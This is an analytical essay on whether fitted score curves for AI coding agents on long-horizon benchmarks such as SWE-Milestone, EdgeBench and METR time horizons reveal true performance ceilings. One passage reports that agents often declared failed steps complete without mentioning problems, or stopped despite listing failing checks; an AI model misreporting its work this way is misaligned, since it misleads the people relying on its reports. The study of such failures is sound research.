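Every extrapolation assumes that the process behind the data won't change. In the exponential curve, a and b are constants, so the formula describes an agent with the same model, tools and habits from the first milestone to the last. More data from that agent would narrow the estimate of its ceiling, but would not show how the ceiling would move if the agent got a better memory or started working differently.

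The invented Lua agent had 2.3 points after five milestones and a fitted ceiling of 2.82. According to the curve, it would earn about 0.15 points on a sixth version of Lua. If the agent first repairs its old arithmetic and then earns 0.6, its total rises to 2.9, which is above the ceiling. If the interpreter stops compiling instead, the agent stays at 2.3, about half a point below the ceiling. The first five scores are compatible with both outcomes.

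### Changes to the harness

ByteDance Seed tested the effect of memory by running Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 EdgeBench tasks with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. In both versions, the agent could keep files and notes outside the window. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after 2 hours and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours.

This could be a higher ceiling or only a head start. We can check this roughly by delaying the log-sigmoid through Claude Opus 4.8's overall averages, which has a ceiling of 54, until it is 5.8 points behind the original at 2 hours. By hour 12, the delayed curve is only 1.6 points behind. The actual gap was much larger, so a simple delay is not enough to explain it. But the curve comes from all 134 tasks, and a smaller window could make it less steep as well as later, so the two ceilings might still be the same.

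The size of the context window also affects comparisons between models. *EdgeBench* used a 1-million-token window for most of its Claude Opus 4.8 runs, but 256,000 tokens for the GPT models and 200,000 for GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 2.9 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the whole benchmark, which is less than the gain from the larger window on the 42 tasks.

Bigger changes to the harness can have bigger effects. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) adds an outer program that sends an existing coding agent through repeated development loops. On GameCraft-Bench, a test of game development, three loops raised the score of GPT-5.5 in Codex from 49.6 to 71.5. Three loops presumably use more computing than one ordinary run, so part of the gain may come from the extra computing rather than the harness. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) isolates the effect of the harness better by comparing seven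 harnesses across three models with the same tasks, prompts and time budgets. It finds that success rates still vary substantially between harnesses when the model stays the same.

Some agents rewrite their own harness. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists two that edit their own code, DGM and SICA. DGM went from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and SICA went from 17% to 53%. Both started low, so some of the gain may have come from catching up with harnesses that people had already built. Live-SWE-agent, which creates new tools while it works, started at 70.6% and reached 75.4%. An agent like this can change its harness in the middle of a run, so a curve fitted to the first hours may describe a harness the agent no longer uses.

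### Repairs and decay during a run

An agent can also change its marginal score without new tools, by starting to repair tests it broke earlier. The imaginary agent from earlier falls from 0.81 to 0.31 over ten milestones because it breaks five old tests at each one and repairs none. If it then starts repairing five old tests per milestone, the damage stops growing, the agent scores 0.31 on every further milestone, and its total rises linearly without limit. If it repairs ten per milestone instead, its marginal score is back to 0.81 by the nineteenth.

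The important threshold is therefore the point where repairs keep up with new damage. The agents in SWE-Milestone were below it. Deng and colleagues found that the agents that sustained progress explored the code before changing it and tested their work consistently, while blind trial and error sped up failure. Similarly, the stronger agents in *EdgeBench* kept their best working version, made focused changes and undid the ones that failed. Weaker agents more often bundled unrelated edits together or trusted their own tests too much.

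These are correlations, and stronger models may both have better habits and write better code. A more direct test would keep the model fixed and change the harness to require repairs, for example by withholding each new milestone until the agent has fixed the tests it broke. If that made the cumulative curve much straighter, the 45% ceiling would turn out to depend largely on a habit that a programmer could change.

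Decay has the opposite effect. If damage begins to spread faster after the window ends, the fitted ceiling is too high.

### A frozen model with new tools

A model is frozen if nobody changes its trained parameters. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that whether a frozen model has a fixed limit depends on what the agent can reach with the software around the model.

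Their argument starts from a quality score with a maximum. Let V₀ be the quality of the agent's first draft, η₁, η₂ and so on the gains from later rounds of revision, and B the best quality the agent can reach. Then, after any number of rounds T,

V₀ + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ B

If V₀ is 0.4 and B is 1, future gains can total at most 0.6. The agent could gain 0.01 in each of 60 rounds, but not in 61. If revision continues indefinitely and never lowers quality, the gains have to shrink towards zero.

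This holds only while the ceiling, B, stays fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and uses it in later rounds. The agent can now check changes it couldn't check before, so the same model can reach better versions of the code. This raises B, and the gains can grow again.

They also assume that every model has an ultimate limit that no harness can raise. If so, a frozen model still levels off in the end, but it may first level off at one B, then gain a tool and climb towards a higher one. Scores from before it had the tool can at best be used to estimate the first B. The ultimate limit could be just above that or far above it.

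Neither assumption is proven. The argument also requires a maximum score, which exists for a single EdgeBench task but not for an endless series of milestones. A larger set of possible changes doesn't guarantee continued progress, because the gains from each new tool might shrink.

The evidence so far is limited. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had agents revise their solutions to 55 software problems over four rounds and found that the gains shrank towards zero. The unsolved problems also became fewer and harder, which could produce the same pattern. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed fell from one commit to the next, but it also fell in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools. Levelling off is evidently not specific to AI agents, and these data can't show what causes it.

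Adding more copies of an agent may not raise B much either. In tests of 30 agents from one model family on 55 problems, there was at least one problem that no agent solved, and 23 that most of the agents failed. The agents differed only in model size, prompt and random variation, so models from different companies might fail on the same problems less often.

The researchers propose an experiment to test the main claim, but have not run it. It would hold the model fixed, add capabilities to the harness one at a time, and measure the gain per round and the number of problems the agent can solve given many tries. The DGM and SICA results are some evidence that rewriting a harness can extend what an agent achieves, but final scores don't show whether a curve that had already flattened began to rise again.

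### New models

A fitted ceiling applies to one model in one harness, so a new model needs a new fit, and it can score much higher. On EdgeBench, GPT-5.4 reached 39.3 points after 12 hours and GPT-5.5 reached 48.4. GPT-5.4 gained 2.8 points between hours 6 and 12. If each further doubling of time had added another 2.8 points, GPT-5.4 would have needed about 114 hours to match GPT-5.5's 12-hour score.

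SWE-Milestone also shows large changes between versions. Each model in the next table ran in its own company's harness.

| Earlier or general model | Score | Later or specialized model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 23.3% | GPT 5.3-Codex | 28.9% |
| GPT 5.2 | 23.3% | GPT 5.2-Codex | 13.5% |
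| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3% |

Claude Opus gained 10.4 points in one version. Another gain of that size would bring it to 46.7% within the original window, above the 45% at which the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 levels off.

Not every new model does better, though. GPT 5.2-Codex, a version specialized for programming, scored almost 10 points below GPT 5.2. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that training for separate coding tasks doesn't necessarily help with long projects. They also found that cumulative precision still flattened for stronger models, but at a higher ceiling, at least up to early 2026.

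It is unclear whether any later model has passed 45%. The benchmark has a public leaderboard, but a search in December 2026 found no SWE-Milestone score for a newer model. The nearest substitute is Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which also has agents repeatedly extend their own code. GPT-6 Astra, which is much newer than any model in the SWE-Milestone study, solved 16% of its 196 checkpoints by the strictest measure and 69% by the loosest. The strict figure suggests that long projects remained hard for that model, but it can't be converted into a SWE-Milestone score because the tasks and scoring are different.

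EdgeBench uses two-hour runs on 18 tasks to measure how quickly newer models improve on older ones. ByteDance Seed chose tasks on which the models' first attempts scored similarly, averaging about 7 points out of 100, to reduce the influence of what a model knew before it started. The gain over two hours grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a span of 221 days. A line fitted to the two leading models at each release date gives a doubling time of roughly three months.

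Later models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. The number of submissions rose for some model families but not others, so more frequent submissions do not explain the trend. The doubling has to end, because an agent that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93. A larger gain in two hours doesn't establish a higher ceiling, because the agent may be reaching the same level sooner.

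### S-curves across release dates

Some researchers fit S-curves to the scores of successive models, plotted by release date. The ceiling of each curve is a forecast about future models, based on the assumption that the way models are developed won't change.

The best-known data of this kind are METR's 50% time horizons. A model's horizon is the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Horizons measure task difficulty, so they don't show how long an agent can keep working.

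METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR did not fit a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, to these results. It had seen no sign of a slowdown, and the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". The formula shows why:

h = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here h is the time horizon, t is the release date, L is the ceiling and t₀ is the date at which h reaches half of it. Long before t₀, the curve is almost the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Making L ten times larger and t₀ later by (ln 10)/k leaves that exponential unchanged, so early data can't distinguish a ceiling from one ten times as high with a later t₀. At a doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate, the shift in t₀ is about 23 months.

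A logistic curve at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the matching exponential, and at 10% of its ceiling it is 10% below. Errors in the estimated time horizons can easily hide differences this small.

#### A sigmoid that later models overtook

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on June 6, 2025. METR's 2025 paper had put it far in the future.

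A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date, with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

Later measurements count strongly against that ceiling. On May 8, 2026, METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The warning suggests that estimates had reached that range three months after Ge and colleagues published their analysis.

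The curve had fitted the original data very well, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they minimized errors in the time horizon itself while METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Errors in the horizon itself are largest for the newest models, so those models have the most influence on the fit. The researchers also say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their result supports that point, although their plateau forecast failed first.

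Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for their ability to reason step by step. When the first levels off, rapid growth in the second can keep the product rising. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then flattens.

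METR's measurements can't test this forecast because they stop too early. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's plot, which ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Even if the forecast had failed, Ge and colleagues could attribute the failure to a third technology that started growing as reasoning levelled off. They say that new breakthroughs could sustain exponential growth. Fitting the two existing curves more precisely would not predict when a third one starts.

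The scale on the vertical axis can also affect the curve's shape. Nguyen and Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time a human needs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A spurt or slowdown on the graph may partly reflect how human time translates into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's measurements up to May.

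#### A limit above 100%

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits curves to the highest score any model had reached over time on each of five benchmarks. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the best-fitting curve levels off at 104%, above the maximum possible score of 100%.

The impossible limit arose because Krakauer fitted four-parameter curves to only ten HumanEval scores, using a formula that allows limits above 100%. He reasonably reads the result as a sign that the scores had not yet levelled off. A straight line fitted almost as well, with an AIC of 37.0 against 34.7 for the S-curve (lower is better).

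The same method gives more believable limits of 94% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The MMLU limit is based on seven scores, and a straight line again fitted them almost as well as the S-curve. The GPQA Diamond limit is based on eight scores, and the S-curve fitted them clearly better. This is good evidence that scores have followed an S-curve so far, but not that 92% is a permanent limit. On the other two benchmarks, a straight line fitted best and gave no limit.

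#### From 23% to 80%

SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, shows how quickly new models can overtake a low score. In early results from Scale Labs, GPT-5, released in August 2025, led with 23.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 23.1%. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had measured by May 2026, at 77.8% and Claude Fable 5 at 80.0%.

Some of the increase may come from better harnesses or from flaws in the test. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that the original set-up gave agents access to the project's full history, and warns that some versions may still allow such exploits. Even so, anyone who took 23% as a lasting limit for AI agents would have been badly wrong within a year.

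Each task in SWE-Bench Pro is a separate repair that starts from a fresh copy of the project. The SWE-Milestone results show that agents can do well on separate tasks and much worse when tasks come in sequence, so a rise from 23% to 80% on separate repairs doesn't establish a similar rise on projects where agents have to build on their own earlier code.

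## From a score ceiling to an unfinished project

Deng and Chen go from a plateau at about 45% to the conclusion that a strong agent could not finish the whole project, even with enough iterations. Written out in full, that argument has five premises:

1. The agent's accumulated score follows a saturating curve.
2. The observed scores determine the ceiling of that curve.
3. The process behind the scores continues unchanged after the observed window.
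4. A longer run moves the agent further along the same axis.
5. A ceiling below full marks means that the agent never finishes the project.

The scores flatten, but curves without a ceiling can flatten in much the same way. Ninety-eight noisy milestone scores aren't enough to tell whether the curve levels off at 45%, at 65% or not at all. A better harness, a habit of repairing old faults or a newer model could each change the process that produced the scores.

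Even if Deng and Chen were right about all of this and the 45% ceiling were exact, their conclusion would still depend on the last two premises, which concern what the graph's two axes measure.

### More milestones are not more time

SWE-Milestone's horizontal axis counts milestones, and an agent can submit each milestone only once. Deng and colleagues also instruct every agent to stop once the queue is empty and it has completed the tasks it took on. A run therefore never includes a period in which the agent has nothing to do except improve old work.

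By the end of the window, the agent has submitted every milestone in the project, so its score on that project is final. The curve can rise from 36% to 45% only if the agent earns points on new milestones, which belong to a longer project. The same is true of more optimistic curves, such as the power law from the earlier example. It passes 100% after about seven windows, but by then the agent has attempted seven times as much work, and the faults from the first window may still be there. We therefore can't use any curve on this axis to determine whether the agent would finish the original project.

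SWE-Milestone offers only indirect evidence about the effect of more time on the same code. GPT 5.3-Codex ran more than twice as long in OpenHands as in Codex and scored slightly lower, but the harness was also different.

The longer runs may not have contained more work. GPT 5.3-Codex averaged 1,047 turns per project in OpenHands and 1,109 in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,970 in OpenHands and 1,891 in Claude Code, although it spent almost three times as many hours in OpenHands. The OpenHands counts cover only some of the projects, but they suggest that much of the extra time went into slower turns.

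More hours also make little difference to an agent that stops early, and the agents Zeng and colleagues tested usually stopped early when they failed a step. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time available. The researchers examined a sample of 2,157 final reports to find out why. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. The agent gave the time limit as a reason in only 3% of failed steps.

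A harness that sent agents back to work would probably most help those that had already listed their unfinished work, because they could start from that list.

### How agents and people use extra time

When an agent keeps working towards one goal, the later hours usually add less than the early ones. *Infrathon* (2026) tests agents on making AI software run faster. Among runs that had a positive score by the halfway point, the median gain in the second half was 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 2.5% for Claude.

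*Infrathon* also compares one long run of 12 or 24 hours with two runs of half the length and four of a quarter of the length, using six tasks and two models. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with several short ones on three of them. In four of the twelve comparisons, the short runs were ahead when they ended but the long run later overtook them, so anyone judging by the early hours would have picked the wrong method.

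*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes four three-day runs in which progress depended more on finding the right idea than on the number of hours. In one of them, Codex reduced an error measure by 99.5% by using a neural network's answer as the starting point for a separate solver. It found this idea well into the run, and nothing in its earlier progress had led up to it. On another task, Codex worked for an extra 60 hours and its results on held-out data got worse. A smooth curve fitted to the early hours would have predicted neither outcome.

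People can keep improving for much longer. RectJoin, a programming contest held in 2022, gave contestants two weeks to write a program that draws rectangles on a grid for the highest possible score. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 later attempted the same problem in five 24-hour runs each. Both improved quickly for the first few hours and had levelled off by the end of the day. The best contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days, and finished far ahead.

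*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a similar result for older models on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

These comparisons are better evidence than the SWE-Milestone curve about the effect of extra time, and they are fairly discouraging for agents. The RectJoin agents stalled although much better solutions existed. But RectJoin is a single problem, nobody ran the agents for the full two weeks, and both models are now several versions old.

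### A few broken tests can halve a score

The last premise is about the vertical axis. Because of the formula for precision, a score of 45% does not necessarily mean that less than half of the project is finished.

Suppose an agent passes all 17 new tests on an average milestone but leaves 50 of the 6,218 existing tests broken. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 18/68, or 0.265, so it scores 42%. Yet the code has every feature in the specification and passes 99.2% of the old tests.

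The effect depends heavily on the number of new tests. If an agent passes all F new tests and breaks B old ones, the formula simplifies to

score = 2(F + 1) / (2(F + 1) + B)

The average of 17 new tests per milestone is high mainly because of scikit-learn, which averages 97. The other six projects average between one and eight. The next table shows the formula's results for typical milestones in four projects, including Dubbo, a framework for building networked services.

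| Project | New tests per milestone | Existing tests | Score with 5 broken | Score with 50 broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubbo | 1 | 6,924 | 44% | 7% |
| go-zero | 2 | 1,812 | 55% | 11% |
| Nushell | 8 | 4,736 | 78% | 26% |
| scikit-learn | 97 | 22,308 | 98% | 80% |

In Dubbo, five broken tests out of almost 7,000 are enough to bring an otherwise perfect milestone's score below 45%, whereas the same number would barely lower the score in scikit-learn.

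Very different agents can also get the same score. On an average milestone, an agent scores 45% whether it passes all 17 new tests but breaks 44 old ones, or passes only 5 new tests and breaks nothing. The first agent may need only one repair to finish, because a single fault can break dozens of tests, while the second still has most of the features to write.

Claude Opus 4.6 was not in the first position, because its average recall was about 56%, which means it failed over 40% of the new tests as well as breaking old ones. Some of the new tests may have failed only because an earlier fault stopped them from running, but repairs alone would probably not have finished these projects.

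Leading models typically score 80% to 90% even when each milestone starts from correct code. A score below 100% therefore doesn't by itself show that damage the agent did to the code earlier has stopped it.

### What one repair would change

An unrepaired fault probably counts against the agent again at each later milestone whose tests cover it, so the timing of a repair matters a great deal. In an imaginary project with 14 milestones, each with 17 new tests, the agent passes every new test but makes one mistake, in the third milestone, which breaks 50 old tests. For simplicity, all later milestones include those 50 tests.

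| When the agent repairs the fault | Average score | Milestones resolved | Tests failing in the final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before submitting milestone 4 | 96% | 13 of 14 | 0 |
| Before submitting milestone 9 | 75% | 8 of 14 | 0 |
| After submitting milestone 14 | 50% | 2 of 14 | 0 |
| Never | 50% | 2 of 14 | 50 |

The last two agents have identical scores, although only one leaves a working project. Its repair comes too late to earn points because the agent can't resubmit anything. So an agent can, in principle, finish a project and still score well below full marks.

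The repair before milestone 9 would also be visible in the cumulative curve. The agent earns 0.42 points on each milestone from the third to the eighth and 1 point on each one after that, so the curve becomes steeper. A saturating exponential curve fitted to the first eight milestones can't reproduce the steepening, because its slope always falls.

### A high score does not mean that the project works

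An agent that passes all 17 new tests at every milestone but keeps failing two old ones averages 95%. If one of those two checks that the program can reopen a saved file, most users would call the project unfinished. The agent's resolve rate is zero, since it never submits a version that passes every test.

The average score and the resolve rate can also rank agents differently. For both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3-Codex, the harness with the lower average score had the higher resolve rate.

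*Beyond Isolated Tasks* reports results on its benchmark, SWE-STEPS, which consists of sequences of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). On 15 sequences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 53 of 80 pull requests when each started from correct code, but only 35 when it built on its own earlier work. Yet it completed two whole sequences in the first case and three in the second. These counts are too small to show that building on its own code helped, but they do show that the share of pull requests passed can fall by a third without a drop in the number of sequences completed.

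The newest models often succeed at much of a task without completing it. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of steps but solved only 18.5% of whole tasks, and for 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded even once. If each step had an independent 56.8% chance of success, an agent would complete a typical eight-step task only about 1% of the time. The actual rate is much higher because successes cluster in certain tasks. The average step score is therefore a poor guide to the completion rate, which is lower than the score itself but higher than the score compounded over a task's steps.

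The resolve rate also describes the code at the time of each submission, so it can be low even when the final project works. In the table of repairs, the agent that fixes its fault at the very end has a resolve rate of 14% but a working project. The most direct measure of completion is whether the final version passes the tests for the whole project.

SWE-Milestone's results suggest that the final versions usually would not pass. Agents resolved mostly early milestones, so most submissions near the end still failed something. This is good evidence, without extrapolating a curve, that the agents had not finished when their runs ended.

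### Why the agents' failure to repair matters

Deng and Chen could reply that the score is justifiably harsh, because users of real software also suffer when an update breaks something that used to work. A company can't release a program on the grounds that 99.2% of its old tests pass. If the agents rarely went back to repair the damage, it is reasonable to expect that they would leave it unrepaired in a longer run too.

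This reply is partly convincing. The agents had instructions to run existing tests or write new ones, and to make sure that existing functions still worked. Repairing old faults would probably also have raised their scores on later milestones, yet they introduced new faults faster than they repaired old ones.

Other experiments suggest that pointing out the damage doesn't always help. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested 12 models on 61 programming tasks and told the agents which stated requirements their code failed to meet. Agents recovered from only 15.4% of failed stages within two rounds of correction. But the strongest model completed 72.1% of the tasks with feedback, so the low average recovery rate partly reflects weaker models.

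In SWE-STEPS, agents also receive the errors from failed tests and have up to three rounds of work on each pull request. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate was still 22 percentage points lower when it built on its own code. The drop for GPT 5.2 Chat was smaller, from 56% to 49%.

The reply supports the narrower claim that agents from early 2026, working without a repair period or outside help, would probably have left these projects with faults. That is a useful warning for anyone planning to use them this way, but it doesn't establish that their scores would level off at 45% or that a night set aside for repairs would achieve nothing.

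### Does the code get worse with each task?

If each task leaves the code worse, repairs should become harder and the pessimistic view becomes more plausible. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. The agent starts with an empty folder and extends its own program at every stage. None of the 15 models tested solved a whole problem. The share of stages on which agents passed all the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end.

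In SlopCodeBench, each stage starts with a new session, and the agent receives the existing code but no record of the earlier conversation, so a long and cluttered session can't explain this decline. SWE-STEPS keeps the agent's memory, and clutter did seem to contribute to failures there. Gemini 3 Pro sorted Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures by cause and attributed 20 of them to the agent working on an earlier pull request instead of the current one. A harness could probably prevent many of those failures by starting a new session for each task.

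SlopCodeBench has no matching runs that start from correct code, so some of its decline may come from later stages being harder. In SWE-STEPS, which has such runs, agents generally passed more pull requests when they started from correct code. Together, the two benchmarks are good evidence that agents' own earlier work hurts their later performance.

Both papers also measured the complexity of the code. Orlanski and colleagues measured the share of a program's complexity in functions with many branches, which are hard to change safely. This share rose in 77% of the agents' runs. It also rose over the histories of 53% of 473 human projects, but about five times more slowly. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* found that agents' code became more complex than the original programmers' code, even on a project where Gemini 3 Pro passed every pull request.

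It is less clear that this kind of decay causes the failures. When Orlanski and colleagues instructed GPT 5.5 to avoid needless code, the share of complexity in such functions fell from 49% to 21%, but the model also passed every test on fewer stages, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. Simpler code by this measure did not make the agent more successful, at least over a handful of stages.

The results from Zeng and colleagues also suggest that failure is persistent but not permanent. Across all their models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure. If only the previous result mattered, the pass rate p would settle where

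p = 0.702p + 0.141(1 − p)

This gives a pass rate of 32%. The actual rate was 40.7% in the first fifth of a task and 27.8% in the last fifth. An agent that kept passing about a third of its steps would slow down early and then gain points at a steady rate, so its total would have no ceiling. The calculation is rough because it treats all models and tasks as alike, and some steps depend little on earlier ones. Still, it shows that strong dependence on past failures doesn't have to stop an agent's progress.

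### An experiment with time for repairs

A direct test would keep the model and harness fixed and change only the opportunity to repair. Researchers could extend SWE-Milestone's projects to at least twice their current number of milestones and compare three versions of each run:

- **Standard:** the agent submits each milestone once and moves straight on to the next, as it does now.
- **Repair periods:** after every five milestones, the queue closes for two hours and the agent works only on the existing code.
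- **Extra time:** the agent gets the same number of additional hours, but spends them on new milestones before submitting them.

The third version is necessary because repair periods also add computing time, so without it a higher score could come from either the repairs or the extra time. The harness would have to keep the agent working for the full period. In half of the repair periods, the agent could also receive a list of failing tests. If the agent did much better with the list, its main problem would be finding the faults rather than fixing them.

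The researchers would run the whole project's tests on the final code, leaving out any that a later milestone had deliberately made obsolete. Alongside the usual scores, they would report how many tests fail and whether the project passes them all, so that repairs made too late to earn points would still be counted.

The cost looks manageable. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code cost about $88 per project, or roughly $620 for all seven. Three runs of each version, with twice as many milestones, would cost about $11,000 plus the cost of the additional hours.

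If the repair periods restored most of the broken tests and later milestones then scored about as well as early ones, the 45% ceiling would mainly reflect a schedule with no time for repairs. If the agents used the repair periods but the tests stayed broken, that would directly support Deng and Chen's answer. The extended sequence in the standard version would also test the 45% forecast.

Code that passes its tests could still have the kind of damage found in Nushell, where the agent deleted a function that later work might need. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* uses a design that could detect such damage, starting the same follow-up task from either human-written or agent-written code. After the last repair period, a fresh agent could attempt one more milestone on both the repaired code and the original programmers' version. A lower score on the repaired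 code would reveal damage that the project's own tests had missed.
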